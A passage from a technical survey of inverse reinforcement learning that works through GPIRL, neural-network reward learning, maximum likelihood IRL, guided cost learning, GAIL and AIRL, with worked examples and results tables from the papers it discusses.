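| Boosted margin planning, all features | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

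The first boosted version matched the demonstrator's average speed exactly, but Levine and colleagues saw it speeding in the right lane. Boosting alone did not help when the algorithm started with all the features, because it could not discard the irrelevant ones.

FIRL's weakness is that it assumes the demonstrator always acts optimally. If a driver makes one mistake, FIRL must find a reward under which that mistake is optimal, which can require a complicated rule unrelated to her preferences.

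### A Gaussian process for the reward

In 2011 Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined a nonlinear reward with a demonstrator who makes mistakes. Their method, GPIRL, models the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. A kernel determines how closely the rewards of two states are related. GPIRL's basic kernel, leaving out a small noise term, is

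$$k(x,x')=\beta\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_j(x_j-x'_j)^2\Big)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the states' feature values, $\beta$ sets the overall variance and $\lambda_j$ is the weight on feature $j$. Suppose two states differ only in feature $j$, by 1. If $\lambda_j=0$, their rewards have a correlation of 1 and must be equal, so the feature is irrelevant. If $\lambda_j=4$, the correlation is $e^{-2}=0.14$, and the rewards can differ widely.

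GPIRL learns these weights along with the rewards $u$ at a set of reference points in feature space, called inducing points. Levine and colleagues used the states on the demonstrated paths and some random extra ones. The reward of any other state is an interpolation, $r(s)=k_s^\top K^{-1}u$, where $k_s$ holds the kernel values between $s$ and the inducing points and $K$ holds those between the inducing points themselves. Apart from a constant, the algorithm maximises

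$$\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\big[Q_r(s,a)-V_r(s)\big]-\tfrac12u^\top K^{-1}u-\tfrac12\log|K|+\log P(\lambda,\beta)$$

The first sum is the log-probability of the demonstrated actions, with $Q_r$ and $V_r$ computed by the maximum causal entropy recursion. The second term penalises rewards that are inconsistent with the kernel, such as very different rewards for almost identical states. The third favours kernels that make the rewards of different states highly correlated, so a feature's weight stays low unless the demonstrations justify raising it. This term could grow without limit as the weights shrank to zero. The prior $P(\lambda,\beta)$ prevents that and also encourages most weights to be small.

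Each step of the optimisation interpolates the reward, solves the decision process and adjusts $u$, $\lambda$ and $\beta$ along the gradient. The objective can have several local maxima, so Levine and colleagues restarted the search from random points. Inverting $K$ takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points, so complicated rewards are slow to learn.

To transfer the reward, the user computes the features of the new states and interpolates again. GPIRL uses only the mean of the Gaussian process and discards its uncertainty. For a state unlike any inducing point, that mean returns to zero. If the familiar states have negative rewards, a learner would prefer the unfamiliar state. Levine and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty to avoid such states or to request more demonstrations there.

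### The GPIRL comparison

The GPIRL study was also the first broad experimental comparison of IRL algorithms. Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL against FIRL, maximum entropy IRL with and without a prior that favours sparse weights, Abbeel and Ng's projection method, LEARCH, MWAL, and the standard and boosted versions of maximum margin planning. They measured value loss in the training world and in four new random worlds, and repeated each test eight times.

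The first task, objectworld, is a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The agent can step in four directions or stay, and 30% of its actions send it in a random direction. The reward is positive in cells that are both within three cells of one colour and within two cells of another, negative in cells that are only within three cells of the first colour, and zero elsewhere. The other colours don't affect the reward. The algorithms received either the distance to the nearest object of each colour or a long list of yes-or-no features such as "within five cells of red". They learned from between 4 and 128 paths of eight steps each.

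With 16 or more paths, GPIRL's rewards produced policies as good as those from the true reward, in both the training worlds and the new ones. Maximum entropy IRL and FIRL improved with more data but still performed worse than GPIRL. With 32 paths, GPIRL also stayed accurate as the number of colours increased from 2 to 12.

The second task was a three-lane motorway where the driver goes as fast as possible but stays below a set speed near police vehicles. With 2 to 64 synthetic demonstrations and yes-or-no features, GPIRL did modestly better than earlier methods on the training road and much better on new random roads. As in the 20% and 60% example above, a reward built on the wrong features looked acceptable on the road where the algorithm learned it.

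Levine and colleagues also collected 2 to 16 human demonstrations of the same task. GPIRL again had the lowest value loss and performed about as well as it did with synthetic data. They took this as evidence that GPIRL's model of mistakes fits the mistakes people make. However, the drivers were trying to follow a rule the researchers had chosen, so there was a true reward to measure against. Ordinary drivers may have preferences that the supplied features cannot express.

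The comparison favoured GPIRL in several ways. Levine and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and say that maximum entropy IRL should do about as well when good linear features are available. They scored each method by the best policy for its learned reward, although the guarantees for Abbeel and Ng's method and MWAL cover only the policies those algorithms produce as they run. The synthetic demonstrations came from the same noisy model that GPIRL and maximum entropy IRL assume. The new worlds had different layouts but the same rules of movement, so the tests provide little evidence about how the methods handle new dynamics.

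*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later compared GPIRL with FIRL and with Choi and Kim's own method, which puts a prior over combinations of features and samples from the posterior. When the objectworld demonstrator was optimal, their method matched GPIRL and used four features, while FIRL built 21. Two of the four were the true rules for positive and negative rewards, and the other two involved a distractor colour. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, which is not the kind of noise GPIRL assumes, their method did better than GPIRL. On the motorway, it did slightly worse than GPIRL.

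Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, adapted GPIRL to continuous control, such as applying torque to the joints of a robot arm. They avoided solving the decision process by considering only small changes to each demonstrated path. Their method favours a reward under which the path is close to a local maximum and small changes to it lower the reward sharply. A driver who takes an indirect route can therefore still provide a useful example by taking each corner well. They found that a linear reward needed fewer demonstrations than the Gaussian process when the features suited it, but the Gaussian process could work with much cruder features.

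### Neural networks

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network $r_\theta(s)$. The gradient of the log-likelihood has two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_s\big(\mu_D(s)-\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s)$$

The gradient used to train the reward network has two factors. The first is the same difference as in maximum entropy IRL, between the demonstrator's visits to state $s$, $\mu_D(s)$, and the expected visits under the model, $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$. The second passes that difference back through the network. If the demonstrator visits a state more often than expected, the update raises the reward of that state and of states with similar representations in the network. With a single linear layer, the method is ordinary maximum entropy IRL.

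The network's main advantage over a Gaussian process is speed. The time the network takes to compute a reward does not depend on the number of demonstrations, while GPIRL's grows with the number of inducing points. In objectworld, GPIRL needed fewer demonstrations, but the network matched it when both had more demonstrations. The network overfitted slightly more as the number of distractors grew.

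Wulfmeier and colleagues then introduced a harder test, binaryworld, in which every cell is red or blue. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in a state's neighbourhood are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Changing the colour of one cell can therefore turn a good state into a bad one, which contradicts the Gaussian process's assumption that states with similar features have similar rewards. A linear reward cannot express this rule either, because turning a given cell blue always changes a linear reward by the same amount.

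A very small network can. Let $n$ be the number of blue cells and write $(x)_+$ for $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the function that each hidden unit computes. Then

$$r=(n-3)_+-3(n-4)_++3(n-5)_+-(n-6)_+$$

is 1 for four blue cells, −1 for five and 0 for every other number. Rules that list the colours of particular cells would need hundreds of combinations to do the same.

In the binaryworld tests, the network reproduced the reward accurately and had a lower value loss than GPIRL, linear maximum entropy IRL and Choi and Kim's method, in both training and new worlds. GPIRL did well on neighbourhoods in its training data but poorly on others. Jin, Damianou and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015). GPIRL performed satisfactorily in their training worlds, but in new worlds it did much worse than their own version, which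 stacks two Gaussian processes so that the first can learn better features for the second.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also gave the network only the raw contents of each cell and let it learn which neighbouring cells matter. The network needed more demonstrations than with hand-designed features, but came close to the same performance. The method still solves the decision process in every round, so it remains impractical in large worlds even with a more expressive reward.

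### Likelihood against squared error

The choice of training objective also affects the result. Maximum likelihood IRL uses the softmax demonstrator of Bayesian IRL, but looks for the single reward that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it maximises

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_E(s)\,\pi_E(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

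Neu and Szepesvári's policy matching minimises the squared difference between the same two policies. When the model's probability for a demonstrated action falls from 1% to 0.1%, the squared error hardly changes, but the log penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9. Maximum likelihood therefore penalises a model more strongly for giving demonstrated actions very low probability.

Ratia and colleagues compared the two methods and MWAL on a version of Neu and Szepesvári's sailing task with a penalty of 100,000 for sailing straight into the wind. Each method learned a linear reward from 5,120 demonstrated trajectories, and the results were averaged over ten runs. The full version calculates how a change in the reward affects all future steps, while the one-step version calculates the effect only one step ahead.

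| Method | Version | True reward collected | States with the right action | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Full | −11.76 | 93.87% | 332 |
| | One-step | −11.76 | 94.53% | 35 |
| Policy matching | Full | −1,630 | 90.90% | 376 |
| | One-step | −416 | 93.91% | 37 |
| MWAL | Full | −15,440 | 83.87% | 523 |
| | One-step | −16,814 | 86.29% | 35 |

The demonstrator also scored −11.76. One-step policy matching chose the right action slightly more often than full maximum likelihood, but its cost was 35 times as high because a few of its mistakes sent the boat into the wind.

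The methods' results were much closer on two small grids, one with a narrow passage beside a pit and one with paths to follow. With the full calculation, all three collected over 0.95 on the narrow passage, compared with the demonstrator's 0.996. Ratia and colleagues built these grids because many earlier tests placed rewards at random, so an algorithm could do well just by finding the goal. Their evidence for maximum likelihood comes from only three tasks, and Montesano had helped to develop the method in 2009. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to nonlinear rewards, and versions with proofs of convergence came later.

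### Blackjack

Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, asked whether an algorithm that isn't given the environment's dynamics could compete with algorithms that are. They proposed two methods, LRP and LPO. LRP uses the demonstrations to estimate how action values depend on the reward weights, then chooses the weights that make the demonstrated actions most probable. LPO fits the action values directly. With the uniform prior used in the tests, LPO is behavioural cloning by logistic regression, and it returns no separate reward.

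Their first test was blackjack, with 201 states, 14 reward features and between 10 and 10,000 games by an optimal player. Maximum margin planning, MWAL and a fully Bayesian method that Dimitrakakis developed with Rothkopf failed to find a good policy even after 10,000 games, and the policies they learned always asked for another card. Maximum causal entropy IRL did better, but did not improve with more games. FIRL was the best of the established methods, and LRP did better still.

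Tossou and Dimitrakakis suggest that their methods outperformed the others because the objectives are convex, which guarantees that the search finds the best solution. Convexity can't be the whole explanation, because maximum margin planning also has a convex objective.

The rankings changed between tasks. On a 32-by-32 grid, LPO was slightly ahead with few demonstrations, and FIRL was competitive when there were more. At tic-tac-toe, FIRL failed completely, while maximum causal entropy IRL, LRP and LPO all learned to play perfectly against a perfect opponent. Against a random opponent, LRP and LPO won more than the demonstrator by taking small risks, and maximum causal entropy IRL equalled the demonstrator.

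LPO's success suggests that when the task and dynamics stay the same, a good imitation method can compete with IRL without inferring a reward. None of the blackjack, grid or tic-tac-toe tests involved retraining a policy under new dynamics, where a learned reward should have the advantage.

### Later tests

Between 2010 and 2015, most researchers tested their own methods in small simulated worlds, and nearly all the algorithms were given the true dynamics. In worlds this small, researchers could compute the best policy for each reward exactly, so poor policy training could not explain a low score. But good results there do not show that a method works with camera images, continuous movement or dynamics it must learn.

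Recent tests cover more of those difficulties but make the reward harder to judge. Liu and Zhang, in *Generalize and Guide* (2026), tested IRL from a few demonstrations on maze navigation, block stacking and robot manipulation. Their method succeeded in 81.2% of attempts on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the strongest competitor on each task. A success rate measures the reward and the policy training together, so a failed attempt could be due to a fault in either.

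## Sampling and adversarial training, 2016 to 2018

Wulfmeier and colleagues' neural network could represent very complicated rewards, but their method solved the decision process again after every change to the network. Solving it repeatedly is impractical for a robot arm with seven joints, because the arm's states are continuous and nobody has exact formulas for what happens when, for example, a plate touches a rack. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers replaced the exact solution with samples from a policy that improves as the reward changes.

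### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, kept the maximum entropy model, in which a trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $R_\theta(\tau)$ has probability $e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/Z$. (They write in terms of costs.) The reward is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. The normalising constant $Z$ is the difficult part, because it adds up $e^{R_\theta(\tau)}$ over every possible trajectory. Guided cost learning estimates it from $M$ trajectories sampled from the learner's own policy $q$, and maximises

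$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_\theta(\tau_i)-\log\left(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}\right)$$

The first sum runs over the $N$ demonstrations, and the division by $q(\tau_j)$ is importance sampling.

Relative entropy IRL also used importance sampling, but took all its samples from one fixed policy. Suppose a task has 1,000 possible trajectories, one with a reward of 10 and the rest with a reward of 0. The true $Z$ is $e^{10}+999$, or about 23,000. A sampler that picks trajectories uniformly has a 90% chance of missing the good one in 100 tries, and then it estimates $Z$ as 1,000. If it finds the good one once, the estimate jumps to about 221,000. A sampler that picks trajectories in proportion to $e^{R}$ gets the right answer from a single try, because $e^{R}/q$ then equals $Z$ for every trajectory. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus produces this kind of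 sampler, so Finn and colleagues train the policy and the reward together:

1. Run the current policy a few times and add the trajectories to a pool.
2. Adjust the reward network to raise the reward of the demonstrations and lower that of the pooled trajectories, in proportion to their importance weights.
3. Improve the policy slightly for the new reward, then go back to step 1.

To improve the policy, the algorithm fits linear models of the dynamics to the latest samples and limits how much the policy can change in each round. The pool must also include demonstrations, because otherwise the network can increase the objective without limit by raising the demonstrations' reward.

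The networks in the simulated tests had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, and a few dozen demonstrations can't determine that many. Finn and colleagues therefore added two penalties. One penalises abrupt changes in how fast the reward rises or falls along a trajectory. The other, for tasks with a single goal, penalises decreases in reward as a demonstration proceeds. In a simulated task of inserting a peg into a hole, the robot failed without the first penalty.

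### Plates and almonds

The main test used a PR2, a research robot, on two tasks. People guided its arm by hand for 20 to 30 demonstrations of each. In the first task, the robot had to place a plate gently into a chosen slot of a dish rack. When the researchers wrote the cost themselves, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate. In the second task, it had to find a cup with its camera and pour 15 almonds into it, and it was scored on the share that ended up in the cup.

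| Task and type of reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy learned with the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic function of the state | 0% | 0% | – |

The pouring policy was much better than the reward. Finn and colleagues conclude that the reward explained the demonstrations only locally, and point out that a user can keep the policy and discard the reward. But the policy reached 84.7% because reward learning continued at the new cup position, so another position would need another round of IRL. Transfer was easier in the plate task because the reward network received the gripper's position relative to the target slot, so the same reward could apply to any slot. In the pouring task, the network had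 to use camera features to locate the cup.

### Matching visits with a classifier

If the policy is what people keep, learning a reward first may be unnecessary. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, started from this objection. They describe a policy by its state-action visits, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tP(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

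These visits determine the policy, since dividing $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives $\pi(a\mid s)$. Ho and Ermon prove that if maximum causal entropy IRL can choose any reward, reinforcement learning on the reward it chooses produces a policy with exactly the demonstrator's visits. This amounts to feature matching with a separate feature for every state and action, where the rewards are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match.

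Exact matching is a bad aim when demonstrations are few, because the learner would have to avoid every state and action missing from the recordings. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching and Syed and Schapire's game both relax this requirement, but they can detect only those differences between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrations that the designer's features capture. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, uses a neural network to find the differences. It borrows the idea from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs.

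In GAIL the discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, which changes only the notation.) Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator to increase $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$, which rewards correct classification.
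3. Take a small reinforcement learning step on the policy, with $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ as the reward and, optionally, a bonus for entropy.

For a fixed policy the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

where $\rho_E$ denotes the demonstrator's visits. Putting this into the objective in step 2 gives, apart from constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of visits. This measure of difference is zero only when they are identical, so without an entropy bonus the ideal policy matches the demonstrator's visits exactly.

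In the two-state world, the demonstrator moves from A to B and stays there, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the learner already stays in B, but in A it stays or moves with equal probability. The best discriminator outputs 0.52 for moving from A, 0.52 for staying in B and 0 for staying in A. The rewards are 0.74 for the first two and 0 for the third, so the next policy update makes staying in A less likely.

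### GAIL's scores

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, most of which require a simulated body to run or walk. They trained the demonstrators on the true reward and recorded trajectories of about 50 steps each. The table gives the true reward collected on five of the tasks. "Feature matching" is a neural-network version of Abbeel and Ng's approach.

| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Demonstrator |
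|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| | 25 | 3,719 | 502 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| | 25 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| | 25 | 3,236 | −5,122 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| | 240 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | – | −67.2 | −4.1 |
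| | 18 | −4.8 | – | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL's advantage over cloning was largest when demonstrations were scarce. Feature matching did as well as GAIL on the hopper but worse than random actions on the ant, presumably because its features missed something important about walking on four legs. The exception to GAIL's success was Reacher, a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target. With four demonstrations, cloning was clearly better than GAIL, and an entropy bonus only partly closed the gap.

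GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. On the half-cheetah task, it used 25 million simulated steps to imitate about 200 recorded ones, while behavioural cloning used no simulation. Ho and Ermon say that GAIL needed about as much interaction as training the demonstrator on the true reward. All of these scores come from the environment in which the demonstrations were recorded, so they measure imitation but not transfer to other environments.

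### Why the discriminator is a poor reward

When GAIL succeeds completely, the learner takes each action in each state as often as the demonstrator does, and the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for all the actions they take. Each of these actions then has the same reward, $-\log 0.5=0.69$, which gives no reason to prefer one over another. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) make this point in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to explain why they don't count GAIL as IRL.

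Stopping early doesn't solve the problem, because GAIL's reward depends on the learner's current policy. With the best discriminator, the reward equals $\log(1+\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$. An action gets a high reward when the learner takes it less often than the demonstrator does, and the reward falls as the learner catches up. A new policy trained from scratch on the last discriminator would therefore be rewarded for correcting the old policy's errors.

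Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, had shown how to keep the reward. The learner can compute the probability $q(\tau)$ that its own policy assigns to a trajectory, so the discriminator doesn't have to learn it. They write the discriminator as

$$D_\theta(\tau)=\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/Z}{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/Z+q(\tau)}$$

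and train only $R_\theta$ and $Z$. At the optimum $D_\theta$ still equals 0.5, but $e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/Z$ now equals the demonstrator's probability of producing the trajectory, so the reward remains inside the network. They prove that training this discriminator is equivalent to guided cost learning. The best $Z$ is the importance-sampling estimate, and the reward and the policy both receive the same updates as before.

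Fu and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to implement this design, and found that it learned poorly. A discriminator that classifies whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy a noisy signal.

### Adversarial IRL

Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), judges one step at a time. In its simplest form the discriminator is

$$D_\theta(s,a)=\frac{e^{f_\theta(s,a)}}{e^{f_\theta(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

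The training loop resembles GAIL's, except that the policy's reward is $\log D_\theta-\log(1-D_\theta)$. Substituting the formula for $D_\theta$ simplifies this to $f_\theta(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so the policy is trained by reinforcement learning on the reward $f_\theta$ plus an entropy bonus.

At the optimum, the learner's policy equals the demonstrator's and $D_\theta$ is 0.5, so $f_\theta(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. Under the maximum causal entropy model, this is the advantage of the action, its value minus the value of the state. The advantage is a valid reward in the original environment because it is highest for the actions the demonstrator took most often. But it stays highest for those actions even if the environment changes and they lead to different states.

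Fu and colleagues illustrate this with three states, S, A and B. In S, action $a$ leads to A and action $b$ leads to B. The only move from A or B is back to S. The true reward is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S. With a discount factor of 0.9, a maximum causal entropy demonstrator chooses $a$ 86% of the time, and AIRL's $f$ becomes the logarithm of each action's probability.

| Step | True reward | Learned $f$ |
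|---|---|---|
| S to A, by action $a$ | 0 | −0.15 |
| S to B, by action $b$ | 0 | −1.95 |
| A back to S | 1 | 0 |
| B back to S | −1 | 0 |

The learned reward $f$ favours the action that originally led to A over the one that led to B, but under $f$ the states A and B themselves are equally good. If the two actions swap destinations, the best policy for $f$ still takes $a$, which now leads to B, and collects a true reward of −1 on every second step. A new policy trained on the true reward would take $b$ and collect 1 instead.

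### Separating the reward from the shaping

The full version of AIRL splits $f$ into a reward term and a potential-shaping term:

$$f_{\theta,\phi}(s,a,s')=g_\theta(s,a)+\gamma h_\phi(s')-h_\phi(s)$$

The algorithm trains two function approximators, $g$ and $h$, together. To transfer the reward, the user restricts $g$ to depend on the state alone, discards $h$ after training, and trains a new policy on $g$. Since $g(s)$ can't assign different rewards to different actions in the same state, the shaping term, computed from $h$, has to account for the demonstrator's preference between them.

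In the three-state world, $g$ can equal the true reward, which is 0 in S, 1 in A and −1 in B. If $h$ is the demonstrator's long-run value of each state, 5.54 for S, 5.99 for A and 3.99 for B, the formula reproduces every learned value in the table. For example, it gives $0+0.9\times5.99-5.54=-0.15$ for the step from S to A. After the swap, a new policy trained on $g$ correctly takes $b$.

Fu and colleagues prove that AIRL recovers the true reward and the value function, each up to an added constant, if it recovers the optimal $f$ and its reward term depends only on the state. The theorem rests on three assumptions about the world:

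- The true reward must depend only on the state. If the demonstrator also dislikes braking hard, for example, $g(s)$ has no way to express that.
- The dynamics must be deterministic. At the optimum $f$ must equal the log-probability of the demonstrator's action, which is the same whatever state comes next. If an action can lead to either A or B, however, the true reward and value function give two different values of $f$. In random environments, Fu and colleagues treat $f$ as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.
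- The states must be linked, a condition they call decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and links can form chains. Every state must be linked to every other.

The three-state world fails the last condition. S can lead to A or B, so those two are linked, but no state can lead to both S and one of the others, so S is not linked to either. A reward of 9 in S, −9 in A and −11 in B therefore fits the demonstrations just as well, with a suitable $h$. This reward still ranks A above B, so it gives the right policy after the swap. But if a new world allowed the agent to stay where it was, an agent maximising this reward would stay in S for ever, although staying in A would earn a true reward of 1 per step. If the agent had been able to stay in place during the demonstrations, all three states would have been linked.

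When the true reward depends only on the state and all these conditions hold, the recovered reward works under any dynamics. Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Later researchers worked out more exact conditions for transfer. The leftover constant is harmless in tasks that never end or have a fixed length, but in a task that can end early, it can determine whether the agent seeks or avoids the ending.

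### The moving wall and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random worlds with 16 states, only one of which carried a reward. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward. When they sampled new dynamics, a policy trained on this recovered reward was optimal, while a policy trained on the state-action version's reward was only slightly better than random.

They then tried two continuous tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze by going around a wall on its left side. For the test they moved the wall, so that the only route was on the right. In the second, the demonstrator was a four-legged robot, the "ant", running forwards. For the test they shrank and disabled its two front legs, so that it had to turn its body around and crawl with its hind legs.

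New policies were trained on each learned reward in the changed environment. GAIL was tested only by policy transfer, which means running its old policy there unchanged. The last row gives the result of training on the true reward.

| Method | What the reward depends on | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory discriminator | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
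| Whole-trajectory discriminator | State only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy transfer | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-action AIRL did about as badly as the unchanged GAIL policy because its reward still favoured the old route, which the wall now blocked. State-only AIRL did almost as well as training on the true reward. On the ant, state-only AIRL was the only method that produced forward movement, but it reached 41% of the score obtained with the true reward. This result supports the theorem's implication that state-only rewards transfer better more than it supports the claim of near-optimal transfer.

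The tests don't compare GAIL's discriminator with AIRL's reward for training a new policy. Later re-tests examined the two methods more closely. In the continuous tasks, AIRL's reward term was also linear in its inputs, and only the shaping term was a neural network. A reward trained only against the latest policy can stop penalising the mistakes of earlier ones, so a new policy trained from scratch may repeat them. To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues mixed in samples from the previous 20 rounds.

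### Scores in the training environment

Fu and colleagues gave each method 50 demonstrations of four standard tasks. When the environment stayed the same, making the reward depend only on the state brought no benefit.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory discriminator | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
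| AIRL, state and action | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

In the training environment, state-action AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well. State-only AIRL did slightly worse on three tasks and much worse on the half-cheetah. Choosing between the two versions of AIRL by these scores would therefore mean choosing the state-action version, which failed both transfer tests.

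### Keeping actions in the reward

In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) argue that state-only rewards are too limited for most robots. Rewards for walking and running usually penalise large forces, and that penalty depends on the action. Without it, their simulated ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over.

Their variant lets the reward depend on state and action, but replaces AIRL's free shaping function $h$ with a quantity called empowerment. A state's empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's action and the next state, or roughly how much the agent's choice can affect where it ends up. A car boxed in by lorries has low empowerment because most actions leave it in about the same place. The algorithm estimates empowerment using a network that predicts which action led from one state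 to the next. It also encourages the policy to seek high-empowerment states, which is meant to stop the policy from copying the demonstrations too narrowly.

Qureshi and colleagues ran their own versions of the two transfer tests with different settings, so their scores can be compared with one another but not with those of Fu and colleagues.

| Method | What the reward depends on | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
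|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | State only | −8.07 | 175.5 |
| AIRL | State and action | −19.28 | 46.1 |
| Empowerment variant | State and action | −7.01 | 348.4 |
| Demonstrator trained on the true reward | – | −4.98 | 432.7 |

State-only AIRL again reached about 41% of the best score on the ant, while the empowerment variant reached 81%. In the training environment, state-only AIRL scored 121 on the half-cheetah, compared with 1,826 for state-action AIRL and 1,870 for the empowerment variant.

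This doesn't contradict the converse theorem of Fu and colleagues, who proved only that an action-dependent reward must fail under some change in dynamics. But the evidence comes from two tasks with five runs each. Empowerment also depends on the dynamics, since it measures what actions can achieve in a particular world, so it may have suited these two changes better than it would suit others.

### One reward for a family of tasks

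All the methods so far learn one reward for one task. If drivers on the same motorway are heading for different exits, AIRL would treat their recordings as the inconsistent behaviour of a single driver. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) extended AIRL to such mixtures with a method called PEMIRL. It gives the reward $f(s,a,m)$, the policy $\pi(a\mid s,m)$ and the discriminator an extra input, a context variable $m$, which might come to represent the exit. The demonstrations aren't labelled by task, so another network, $q(m\mid\tau)$, infers the context from a whole trajectory.

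Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Take some demonstrations and infer a context from each.
2. Run the policy with each context held fixed.
3. Adjust the inference network and the reward so that it becomes easier to recover the context from the learner's trajectories.
4. Update the discriminator and the policy as in AIRL.

Without step 3, the reward network could ignore the context $m$ and learn an average of all the tasks. Step 3 increases a lower bound on the mutual information between $m$ and the trajectories that the reward produces, so different contexts have to lead to different behaviour.

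Given one demonstration of a new task, the learner infers the task's context, inserts that context into the reward and trains a policy. Yu and colleagues report that this worked in simulated tasks with a point in a maze, an ant, a sweeping robot and an arm that pushes objects. The new task has to come from the same family as the training tasks, so a learner trained on drivers heading for exits could infer a new exit but would have no context for a driver trying to save fuel. The method also assumes that all tasks share the same dynamics, and part of its derivation, like AIRL's theorem, requires those dynamics to be deterministic.

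## Tests and repairs of the adversarial methods, since 2018

In many of the tasks on which researchers test GAIL and AIRL, the episode ends when the simulated robot falls over, and the agent collects no further reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this rule alone can produce a respectable score. They fixed GAIL's discriminator at an output of 0.5 for every state and action, so its output did not distinguish the demonstrator from the learner. The usual GAIL reward, $-\log(1-D)$, was then 0.69 at every step.

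A policy trained on this constant reward, without demonstrations, reached about a third of the demonstrator's score on the hopper, a one-legged robot, and beat behavioural cloning. It learned to stay upright because longer episodes collected more reward.

### The sign of the reward

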